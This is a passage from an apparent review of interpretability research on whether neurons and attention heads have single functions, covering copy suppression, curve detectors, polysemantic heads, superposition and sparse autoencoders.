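Before this study, researchers had seen heads lower the score of the correct answer in two artificial settings. One uses sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone, and the model has to predict "John". Some heads copy "John" to the output, while others, including L10H7, lower its score. The other setting uses random sequences that repeat. Some heads detect the repetition and lower the score of the token that should come next, whereas induction heads raise it.

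Copy suppression explains L10H7's behaviour on both tasks without any knowledge specific to either. When other heads predict a token that is already in the text, L10H7 suppresses it. Across several families of models, McDougall and colleagues found that heads that suppressed the right name also tended to suppress the repeated token. Someone who studied only the first task might conclude that L10H7 tracks who gave what to whom, or, from the second task alone, that it detects repeated sequences. The best reason to look for a general account is probably that it avoids giving the head two functions where one is enough.

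The rule also helps explain self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers ablate earlier ones. If we remove the heads that copy "John", L10H7 has less to suppress, so the score for "John" falls by less than expected. In this task, L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. Other heads compensated by a different mechanism.

A good description of what a head does may not explain why it does it. L10H7 also makes the model less confident, and removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The head could have developed to correct overconfidence, to stop naive copying, or for some other reason. McDougall and colleagues don't know which, and they point out that a head's main function after training may differ from the reason it formed.

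### Where the account of L10H7 falls short

The main gap is in explaining how the head detects a prediction. If it responds only to the output direction of the predicted token, removing everything else from the input that determines where it attends should leave its attention roughly the same. When McDougall and colleagues tried this, they recovered only 25 percent of the head's effect. Allowing for related word forms and fitting two extra numbers for each token raised this to 61 percent. In an accompanying post, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that they had long been convinced the output direction was the main input, until this test showed otherwise, and they call this gap the main limitation of the project.

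The failed test does not show that L10H7 has an unrelated second function. On the prompts where removing the output direction reduced the head's attention most, removing everything else tended to reduce it too, which suggests both parts of the input support the same behaviour. Of 57 cases that the improved version still got badly wrong, 39 involved a capitalised word, and the researchers suspect most of these are copy suppression that their test missed. But they write that the head clearly has other important functions, and they do not explain when it suppresses a copy or how strongly.

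The rule is also slightly too narrow. In 42 percent of the cases where the head attended substantially to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the head performs "semantic copy suppression", a broader version of the same function.

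The account may not apply to larger models. Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also have copy-suppressing heads, but the effect of each head was much weaker. Some suppressed copies in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. According to the accompanying post, no other head was as clean as L10H7 when its output was restricted to the tokens' output directions. Larger models may divide copy suppression into narrower functions, each with its own head, or spread it over heads that also do other things. The measurements don't settle which, and only the first possibility would fit the view that important features get dedicated components.

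### Curve detectors

The strongest evidence that a neuron can have one main function comes from ten curve detectors in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) makes the unusually strong claim that these neurons are pure, meaning that they are not polysemantic and have "no meaningful secondary function". Each neuron responds most to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Colour, brightness and texture make little difference.

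"Curve Detectors" examines one neuron, 3b:379, in particular detail. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when it was rewarded for producing different kinds of images. This only covers strong activations, so Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The images came from the full range of activations, including negative values before the ReLU. Strong activations came from clear curves and weak ones mostly from imperfect curves, such as those that were too flat or slightly rotated. The most negative values came from curves facing another way. The neuron's response therefore weakens as the image becomes less like its preferred curve, as one would expect if it had a single function.

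The neuron fires on about 11 percent of inputs, mostly weakly, and very few of these firings are to clear curves. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each firing by its strength and found that curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the summed activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They have some evidence of labelling errors: when they traced the activation back to the previous layer, they found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. But they did not relabel the images and recalculate the share, so the 55 percent alone would be weak support for purity.

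Synthetic images provide better evidence. The researchers drew curves with different orientations and radii, and some of them activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. It also responded weakly to angles if one side lined up with the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. Curve detection therefore explains these weaker responses without a second feature. The tests also showed that the neuron can be unreliable even if detecting curves is its only function, because barely visible changes in a curve can alter its activation by several standard deviations.

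In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the network's weights and built their own curve neurons by hand. These approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is a much harder test than labelling examples, because rebuilding a neuron requires knowing how it works, not just which images activate it. However, the comparison used synthetic curves, so it gives little evidence about rare responses to other things.

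This work took months for ten neurons, although the researchers had expected it to take a week. They say they understood the basics at first glance, and that most of the work was filling in details and convincing sceptics. Curves are also a favourable case because they are easy to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the image, so researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels.

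*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve features in the same layer that the ten neurons don't account for and that can't be seen by looking at neurons individually. It also found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. These findings are consistent with the claim that 3b:379 detects curves, but they show that a correct account of every clean neuron would still miss part of what the layer represents.

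### Features hidden in small activations

An experiment with language models gives a more general reason to doubt that clean-looking neurons have only one function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to train models whose neurons would be easier to interpret. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

which multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction between 0 and 1 that is larger for neurons with larger inputs. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps an activation of about 3.8. If all four have an input of 1, each ends up with only 0.25. The function therefore favours features that have their own neuron and weakens those that are spread over many.

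This made the neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard overall size, restored the performance. In a blinded test, the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron and took a minute or two to decide whether one rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. About 60 percent of neurons passed, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent.

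Elhage and colleagues suspect that the LayerNorm restored performance partly by bringing back superposition. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes all its activations small, but the LayerNorm can enlarge them again when no stronger feature is present. One of the researchers tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", mostly as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and he knew which group each example came from, but the difference was large.

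This is a problem for the argument that secondary features interfere only mildly. A feature that gives 100 neurons an activation of 1 each has the same overall strength as one that gives a single neuron an activation of 10 (the square root of 100 × 1² is 10). Someone who studies the 100 neurons one at a time could dismiss the feature as a minor impurity in each, but later layers can still read it clearly by combining them. The loss of performance without the LayerNorm is circumstantial evidence that models need such features, although the LayerNorm may also have helped by making training easier.

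Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU a net improvement, because it let them understand many features they could not identify before, especially in the first layer. Olah defends mostly monosemantic neurons in the same way, arguing that other features may be hidden in the small activations, but the ones we can see seem to be the most important. This is a good reply if we want to know a neuron's main function, but it doesn't help if we want to know everything the neuron does. Elhage and colleagues warn that looking only at the clean activations could make us wrongly think we have understood all the features.

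They also later became more pessimistic about their test. A neuron that is monosemantic when it fires strongly may not be monosemantic in general, particularly if researchers designed the model to make strong activations look clean. The curve-detector study is less open to this criticism because it sampled the full range of activations. The copy-suppression study averaged over all text, and its lower figure of 45 percent comes from the measure that gives more weight to the head's weak effects.

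### More recent accounts of single heads

In 2025 and 2026, no one appears to have claimed to explain a larger share of a component's effect across a whole training distribution than the 76.9 percent for L10H7. One half of another GPT-2 Small head, L1H5, now has a more exact account. This head makes words attend to others in the same category but not to repeats of the same word, so "dog" attends to "cat" and "horse" but not to another "dog". If there is no related word, the head attends to the start of the text.

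The explanation comes from the matrix that determines the head's attention. Its symmetric part alone reproduces the pattern, and the score it gives a token x for attending to itself is

Σᵢ λᵢ (pᵢ · x)²

where the pᵢ are the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it only stretches or reverses, and the λᵢ are the corresponding eigenvalues. The squares can't be negative, so only negative eigenvalues can lower the score, and 33 of the 64 are negative. Making them more negative strengthens the effect, while shrinking them or reversing their sign makes tokens attend to themselves more. Related words continue to attend to each other throughout.

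This intervention provides a kind of causal evidence about attention that is missing for L10H7. But the account doesn't cover what L1H5 writes to the residual stream, and the tests mostly used shuffled lists of words from hand-picked categories. The account describes one behaviour precisely, but nobody has measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text it explains, so it is only weak evidence that this behaviour is the head's main function.

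## The view that most components are mixtures

We can infer little about most components from the few that are well understood. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads, and a model that has to continue prose, program code, web addresses and numbered lists seems to need many more than 144 ways of moving information between tokens, which it couldn't have if each head did only one thing. Researchers who think most components are mixtures therefore regard L10H7 and the curve detectors as exceptions. Their evidence comes mainly from observing how components behave on ordinary text instead of on a single task.

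### Every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads and estimated that at least 90 percent have several unrelated roles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer. Every feature it learns is a direction in the combined output of the layer's 12 heads, so the direction can be cut into 12 slices, one for each head. Head k's share of feature i is

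hᵢₖ = |dᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |dᵢⱼ|

where dᵢₖ is the slice of feature i that belongs to head k, and the sum runs over all heads in the layer.

For each head, one of the researchers took the ten features with the highest shares and looked at the text that activated them. If all ten seemed closely related, the head became a candidate for monosemanticity. Only 14 heads (9.7 percent) met this standard. One of them, L8H1, seems to copy prepositions such as "with" and "from". Another, L1H5, had features that all concerned successions or pairs, which roughly fits the account that it links words in the same category.

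The other 130 heads make up the 90 percent. In eight of them, or between 5 and 6 percent of all heads, all but one or two of the ten features were related. If we count these eight as having one main function, as Olah would probably do with a component in the borderline regime, 122 heads remain, or 85 percent. Four of these 122 had exactly two roles. The 90 percent figure therefore depends on a strict standard, under which one unrelated feature in ten makes a head polysemantic.

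The count could be wrong in either direction. A head that passed may have other roles among its lower-ranked features, so some of the 14 candidates could be polysemantic too. A head with a single function could also fail the test because the autoencoder had learned a poor feature. About one in five of the sampled autoencoder features had no clear interpretation, and in layer 8 about two in five had none. The phrase "about 90 percent", which Kissane and colleagues also use, is therefore safer than "at least 90 percent".

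The researchers checked one head, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Removing L10H2 raised the prediction error most on both sets. This is good evidence that L10H2 has two roles, but they did not check the other 129 heads this way.

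### Heads that do different things in different texts

Researchers first noticed head 1.4 (head 4 in layer 1) of a small four-layer model without neurons because, within the same prompt, it attended to the preceding tokens in some places and acted as an induction head in others. They then ran the model on 5,000 random samples of its training data (web text and code) and collected about 5 million rows of attention weights. Each row records how the head distributes its attention from one token across the tokens up to and including it.

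They labelled a row only if a simple behaviour accounted for at least 95 percent of the attention. The most common behaviour was attending to a few preceding tokens. In many other rows the head attended only to the markers at the start and end of a text, so it was probably inactive. Some rows mixed attention to preceding tokens with induction, and a large group fitted no label. After a line break followed by three or seven spaces, about 87 percent of rows had no label, but in many of these the head was attending to an earlier line break with a larger indentation.

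To test whether these behaviours matter, the researchers wrote prompts in which the correct next token depends on one of them. Then, at the position where the behaviour should occur, they made the head attend only to the start of the text.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first | Mean probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a larger indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
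| Attending to preceding tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The same change at other positions made little difference, so the drops come from the specific behaviour and not from general damage to the head. All three behaviours matter on prompts that require them. But the prompts followed templates, so these figures don't measure how much each behaviour contributes on ordinary text, and the unlabelled rows may contain more behaviours.

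A more recent example is a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Earlier work had found that this head helps the model keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the head with a tool that displays a head's attention across a large collection of text, and found two more behaviours. The model receives years from 1000 to 1999 as two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

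Tokens that look different to us can produce similar activations, so the three behaviours could still have been one inside the head. Luger and colleagues therefore looked at the vectors that determine where the head attends (queries and keys) and at the vectors it writes. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. All three kinds of vector formed separate clusters for line breaks, years and word pieces. They treat this as a first check, since the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. They propose a harder test but have not carried it out. It would replace the head with three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce its output.

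The researchers report that the three behaviours cover most of the examples they looked at, but they give no percentages. They chose this head because its behaviours separate cleanly, so it is a poor guide to the average head, but they found it without much searching and expect to find more like it. Even for this head, a correct label was incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, which they had not noticed in the attention patterns.

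Luger and colleagues also explain why mixtures may be easier to sustain in heads than in neurons. A neuron adds its output to the residual stream along a single direction, so later layers generally need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write the results of different behaviours in different directions, which later components can distinguish using this head alone. A head can therefore have unrelated roles without superposition, so there is less reason for it not to have several.

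### A head with measured shares

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a head's benefit comes from its main behaviour. A successor head raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "third" after "second". To identify these heads from the weights, the researchers took each token in eight kinds of sequence and calculated what a head would write if it attended only to that token. They counted it as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, the true successor scored higher than every other item in the sequence. They found such heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2.

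The head with the highest score in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0, would look monosemantic if this were the only test. To see what it does on ordinary text, Gould and colleagues took 128 random passages of 512 tokens each, replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average, and selected the predictions that got worse. They sorted these predictions by fixed rules:

- Succession: the correct next token is the successor of one of the five tokens to which the head attends most.
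- Acronyms: the correct token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most attended token, as when the head attends to "Defense" and the next token is "OSD".
- Copying: the correct token is itself among the five most attended tokens.
- Greater-than: the correct token comes later in a sequence than an attended token but is not its successor, such as "third" when the head attends to "first".

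Succession accounted for 38.2 percent of the total reduction in prediction error on these cases. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7 percent fitted none of the rules. This is about as close as anyone has come to describing a component of a real language model as 38 percent one thing and 62 percent something else. The percentages are shares of the same quantity as in the last row of the table for the made-up neuron, but they leave out predictions the head made worse. Succession's share would presumably be larger in text with more numbered lists.

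The result shows a limit of evidence from weights. The weight calculations for L10H7 and L12H0 were similar, and they show that a head can perform a function, not that it does little else. For L10H7, only the ablation on ordinary text tests how much else the head does. The two heads' percentages aren't directly comparable, because 76.9 percent is a share of the change in the model's predictions, whereas 38.2 percent is a share of the head's helpful effect.

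The combination of succession and acronyms also surprised Gould and colleagues. In the toy models, features share a dimension most easily when they rarely occur together. But a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with either "Second" or "FLC", so the two tasks don't occur in completely different contexts.

### Neurons that fire for unrelated phrases

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that represent specific properties of text. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the property. They tested more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

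One set of properties consisted of 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. The researchers searched for neurons that fire on the compound but not when either word is paired with a different one. Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", but across 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

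The model can still recover individual phrases by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", but each also fires on many other inputs, sometimes more strongly. Since those other inputs differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

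Two-word phrases are well suited to this arrangement. There are far more of them than neurons, and only one can end at any token, so no two interfere with each other. In an idealised version, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, which suppress partial matches. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect, but it covers every neuron in the seven models, so it supports a more general claim about early layers than the 21 compound words could.

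In the middle layers, the same study found neurons that look monosemantic, each responding to the context of a whole passage, such as French text, Go code or US patents. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent and hardly affected other text. In the largest, with about 524,000, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2 percent. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons really are monosemantic, but stress that this is extremely hard to prove because a second feature could be so rare that a random sample would miss it. Their results are strong evidence that most neurons in early layers are mixtures, but much weaker evidence for the middle layers.

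### Automatic explanations of every neuron

Probes find only the properties researchers think to test. In 2023, OpenAI tried to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL automatically. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), GPT-4 received five passages in which a neuron had been most active and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a score of about 0.71 means the predictions, after linear rescaling, account for half the variance.

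OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that explanations for more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), the average score was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2 percent of the variance. Scores were lower in later layers.

We would expect low scores if most neurons were mixtures, but low scores have other possible causes. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent a single concept for which people have no word. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, so the low scores were partly due to GPT-4 itself. It was shown only each neuron's strongest activations, which can hide a common feature that activates the neuron less strongly, as in the made-up neuron.

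The neurons with high scores may be better evidence for mixtures. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 fire on everything their descriptions cover and on nothing else. On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the test sentences that matched their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the sentences they fired on matched. A neuron described as responding to days of the week, for example, failed to fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

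The original scores could miss such errors because each used only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. But the audit counted any positive activation, however weak, so it may overstate the mixing. Someone who thinks components have one main function could reply that many of the activations that don't fit the descriptions are too weak to matter. Huang and colleagues also tested whether copying neurons' activations from one prompt to another changed the model's answers as the descriptions would imply, and found no evidence that it did.

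More recent methods can give a neuron several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* re-examined a neuron in layer 47 that OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic" and found that it responds to a wide range of concepts. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use several language-model agents to sort a neuron's activations into groups, describe each group and revise the descriptions when their predictions fail. These descriptions predict activations significantly better than those from methods that make a single attempt. This is useful progress in describing neurons, but weaker evidence that they are mixtures. A longer list of descriptions can fit better even if the neuron has one function that is hard to put into words, and some of the improvement may come from the repeated revisions.

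### Who decides that two roles are unrelated?

Most of this evidence relies on someone's judgement that a component's two roles are unrelated. But a component that looks like a mixture to us could be responding to what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a machine-specific concept, a coherent unit of information with no natural description in human terms.

Luger and colleagues describe another head in Haiku 3.5 that looks like a mixture, but their best guess is that it is monosemantic. It was known for selecting the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions, and it was also active when the model classified sentiment or continued a dialogue. But it always copied content from the token it attended to, and it seemed to attend to whatever the model had marked as relevant to what came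 next. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, yet the head's weights map them close together. By contrast, when the researchers did the same analysis for years in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years. They looked at only a handful of examples for the answer-selection head, though, and can't yet describe its function precisely enough to test it.

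This objection weakens the survey of GPT-2 Small the most. Each of the ten features of head L5H10 responds to a particular context and raises the scores of words that suit it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but the researchers concede that it could plausibly be a single, general "context" head. Nobody knows how many of the 130 heads would change category if a second annotator interpreted their features more broadly. That matters because the survey is the main source for the claim that *most* heads are mixtures, while the studies of single heads show only that some are.

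A formula can make the judgement more consistent but cannot replace it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) groups the images that best represent a vision neuron and scores the neuron as more polysemantic when the groups' directions in a separate model diverge more. An alternative formula did worse in a user study, so human judgement is still the standard for these scores.

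For L12H0, the objection affects only some of the categories. Succession and greater-than could well be one function, since the head's weights generally favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones. Combining them would raise the main share above 38.2 percent, but acronyms don't seem to fit the same description. Head 1.4 is less certain. The ablations show that its three behaviours matter, but the researchers made no real progress in explaining how the head produces them, so they can't rule out a common rule.

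The line-width head and the compound-word neurons are stronger evidence for mixtures. The line-width head's clusters come from its own activations, and the researchers labelled its behaviours separately, using fixed rules about tokens. For the neurons, nobody has suggested what the phrases "prime factors" and "International Coven" have in common.

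## The view that features should be read from whole layers, not single components

Some researchers accept that most neurons and heads are mixtures, and that this limits what we can learn from any one of them. They still expect to find clean features by looking at all the components of a layer together. The three mixed neurons that together identify "social security" show why this might work.

### Three features in two neurons

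A small example makes the argument precise. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features by the directions

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

which all have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The two coordinates are the activations of the two neurons. Some are negative, so these can't be ReLU neurons, or else we have to measure them before the ReLU.

The first neuron has an activation of −1/2 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present, so nobody can tell the two cases apart from this neuron alone. Feature 1 accounts for 67 percent of its squared weight, and features 2 and 3 account for 17 percent each. The second neuron distinguishes feature 2 from feature 3 but doesn't respond to feature 1.

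With both neurons, we can take the dot product of the layer's activation with each of the three directions and apply a ReLU to the results:

| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−1/2, √3/2) | −1/2, 1, −1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−1/2, −√3/2) | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
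| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

This method exactly recovers any feature that is active alone, whatever its strength. When two features are equally strong, it recovers each at half strength. If their strengths are unequal, the weaker one can disappear. For example, values of 1 and 0.4 give dot products of 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the second to zero. When all three features are equally active, the method returns zero for all of them.

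The trouble with pairs comes from the method of reading, because the layer still contains both values. If we know that at most two features are present, we can recover their values from the dot products r₁ and r₂ before the ReLU, as (4r₁ + 2r₂)/3 and (2r₁ + 4r₂)/3. For 0.8 and −0.1, these formulas return 1 and 0.4. When all three features are active, no method can recover their values, because the layer stores only the differences between them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by using the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same two coordinates.

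### What it means to recover a feature

A method that estimates feature values from a layer's activation is called a decoder. Shi and colleagues measure how well a decoder recovers feature i by

R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of fᵢ)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the feature's average. They then define superposition, following Prieto and colleagues, by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's, and a single decoder must recover every feature with a score of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error tolerance. Whether features count as recoverable therefore depends on the decoder, the tolerance and how often the features occur together.

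We can calculate this score for the three-feature layer. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present independently with probability p, the ReLU decoder scores

R² = 1 − p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p))

for every feature. That is 0.995 when each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, 0.94 at 10 percent and only 0.25 at 50 percent. The best linear decoder scores 2/3 however rare the features are, so the ReLU is better whenever p is below 1/3. Shi and colleagues find the same pattern when two features share one dimension, where a linear decoder can't exceed 1/2. They warn that a poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent.

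No decoder that reads only the first neuron's activation can score above 1/2 at detecting feature 2, however rare the features are. With both neurons, the score approaches 1 as the features become rarer. This is the best argument for studying layers, at least when features are sparse.

### How many features can be active at once

In real layers, many features are active at once. Shi and colleagues compare how wide a layer must be for different decoders to recover every combination of up to k active features. A single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features that could have produced the activation needs a width of only about k log(d/k), where d is the total number of features. If we ignore the logarithms, ten times as many active features require roughly a hundred times the width for the linear map and ten times for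 the search. The search only works if the features' directions are suitable, and spreading them far apart doesn't ensure this. The three directions in the example are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, and they still cancel out.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the decoder from the toy models, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists which features are present (1) or absent (0). They asked only whether it identifies the right set of active features, so a pair that comes out at half strength still counts as a success. Their test for whether a suitable bias exists considers each feature in turn. An absent feature must stay at or below zero even when the k others that overlap with it most positively are all active. A present feature must stay above zero even when the k − 1 others that overlap with it most negatively are active. A bias can satisfy both requirements exactly when

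(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring their signs) < |wᵢ|²

for every feature i. In the three-feature layer there are no positive overlaps and every negative one is −1/2. The left-hand side is 1/2 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, so the decoder always identifies up to two features but not three.

The paper's larger example has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and each pair has an overlap of either 1/7 or −1/7. The test gives 5/7 for k = 3 and 1 for k = 4, so the decoder is sure to work only for up to three active features. The paper also includes an input with six active features that the decoder gets right. The decoder fails only when many overlaps add up in the same direction, which seldom happens by chance. In general, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that well-arranged directions in d dimensions allow on the order of √d active features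 if every combination has to work. If features are active at random and independently, recovery succeeds with high probability for up to the order of d/log n active features, where n is the total number of features.

Features in real text aren't independent, so the second result may be too optimistic for language models. Both results also assume that we know the feature directions, which we don't in a trained model. Shi and colleagues treat finding the directions as a separate problem from reading values along known ones.

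### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders try to solve both problems at once. Bricken and colleagues chose them partly because a stronger search method might find features in the activations that the model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a layer of neurons, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model is. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activation vector x for each token.
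2. For each of its units, the autoencoder computes fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), where the vector eᵢ and the biases b and cᵢ are learned. The number fᵢ is the estimated value of feature i. There are usually many more units than neurons.
3. It then tries to rebuild the activation vector as x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1.
4. Training adjusts everything to make |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ as small as possible, on average over all recorded activations.

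The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term penalises the use of features. Without the second penalty, an autoencoder with so many units could learn to copy its input. The penalty makes most of the fᵢ zero for any given token, so each activation uses only a few entries from the dictionary of learned directions. If we set eᵢ and dᵢ to the three directions in the example and all biases to zero, we get the dot products and ReLU from the table.

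The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature values. If only one feature is active, with a true value of t, the loss is (t − fᵢ)² + λfᵢ. This is smallest when fᵢ = t − λ/2, so even a dictionary with the correct directions leaves some error.

### What the dictionary tells us about one neuron

The dictionary also gives an exact description of each neuron in the layer. The activation of neuron j is

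xⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢⱼ + errorⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the entry for neuron j in direction i. These entries are fixed once the autoencoder is trained, while the feature values and the error change from one input to the next. For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and a bias term of 0.1. One active feature has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on this neuron, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 0.2. They contribute 1.5 and 0.2, which leaves an error of 0.2. On this input, the neuron's activation is 75 percent the first feature, 10 percent the second, 5 percent bias and 10 percent unexplained.

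This mixture is a weighted sum. Some weights can be negative, and then one feature can contribute more than 100 percent of the total. Thousands of features may also have some weight on the neuron, so a researcher could understand every one of them and still have no short description of what the neuron does.

The equation is always exact because the error is defined as whatever the features don't account for. It would also hold for randomly chosen directions, so it is informative only if the error is small and the features are meaningful.

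### What the dictionaries contain

Bricken and colleagues tested this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active.

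This feature is barely detectable in individual neurons. The researchers checked the twenty inputs that most activated each neuron and found Arabic text for only one neuron, in a single example. The feature's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Yet when the researchers subtracted the feature from the layer's activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, not on their effects on the output, so this is good evidence that the model uses the feature.

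Bricken and colleagues picked this feature because it is easy to check. To assess more typical features, one of them scored the interpretability of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the full range of activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis, and they loosely counted scores above 8 as quite interpretable. They also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. It found many features for single tokens but little else that made sense, so the richer features seem to come from what the model learned and not just from the text.

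In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated this on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the dictionaries were trained only on activations from text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to many kinds of errors in program code, and raising it made the model report an error in code that had none.

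The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so this dictionary doesn't rewrite any neuron's activation. Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features were copies of neurons in earlier layers. For 82 percent of the features they sampled, no such neuron's activation correlated with the feature's above 0.3. They also found randomly chosen features significantly easier to explain than randomly chosen neurons, which typically responded in several unrelated contexts. These results support the claim that, in both a tiny model and a large one, a layer can contain clear features even when its individual neurons aren't clear.

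### Functions spread over several attention heads

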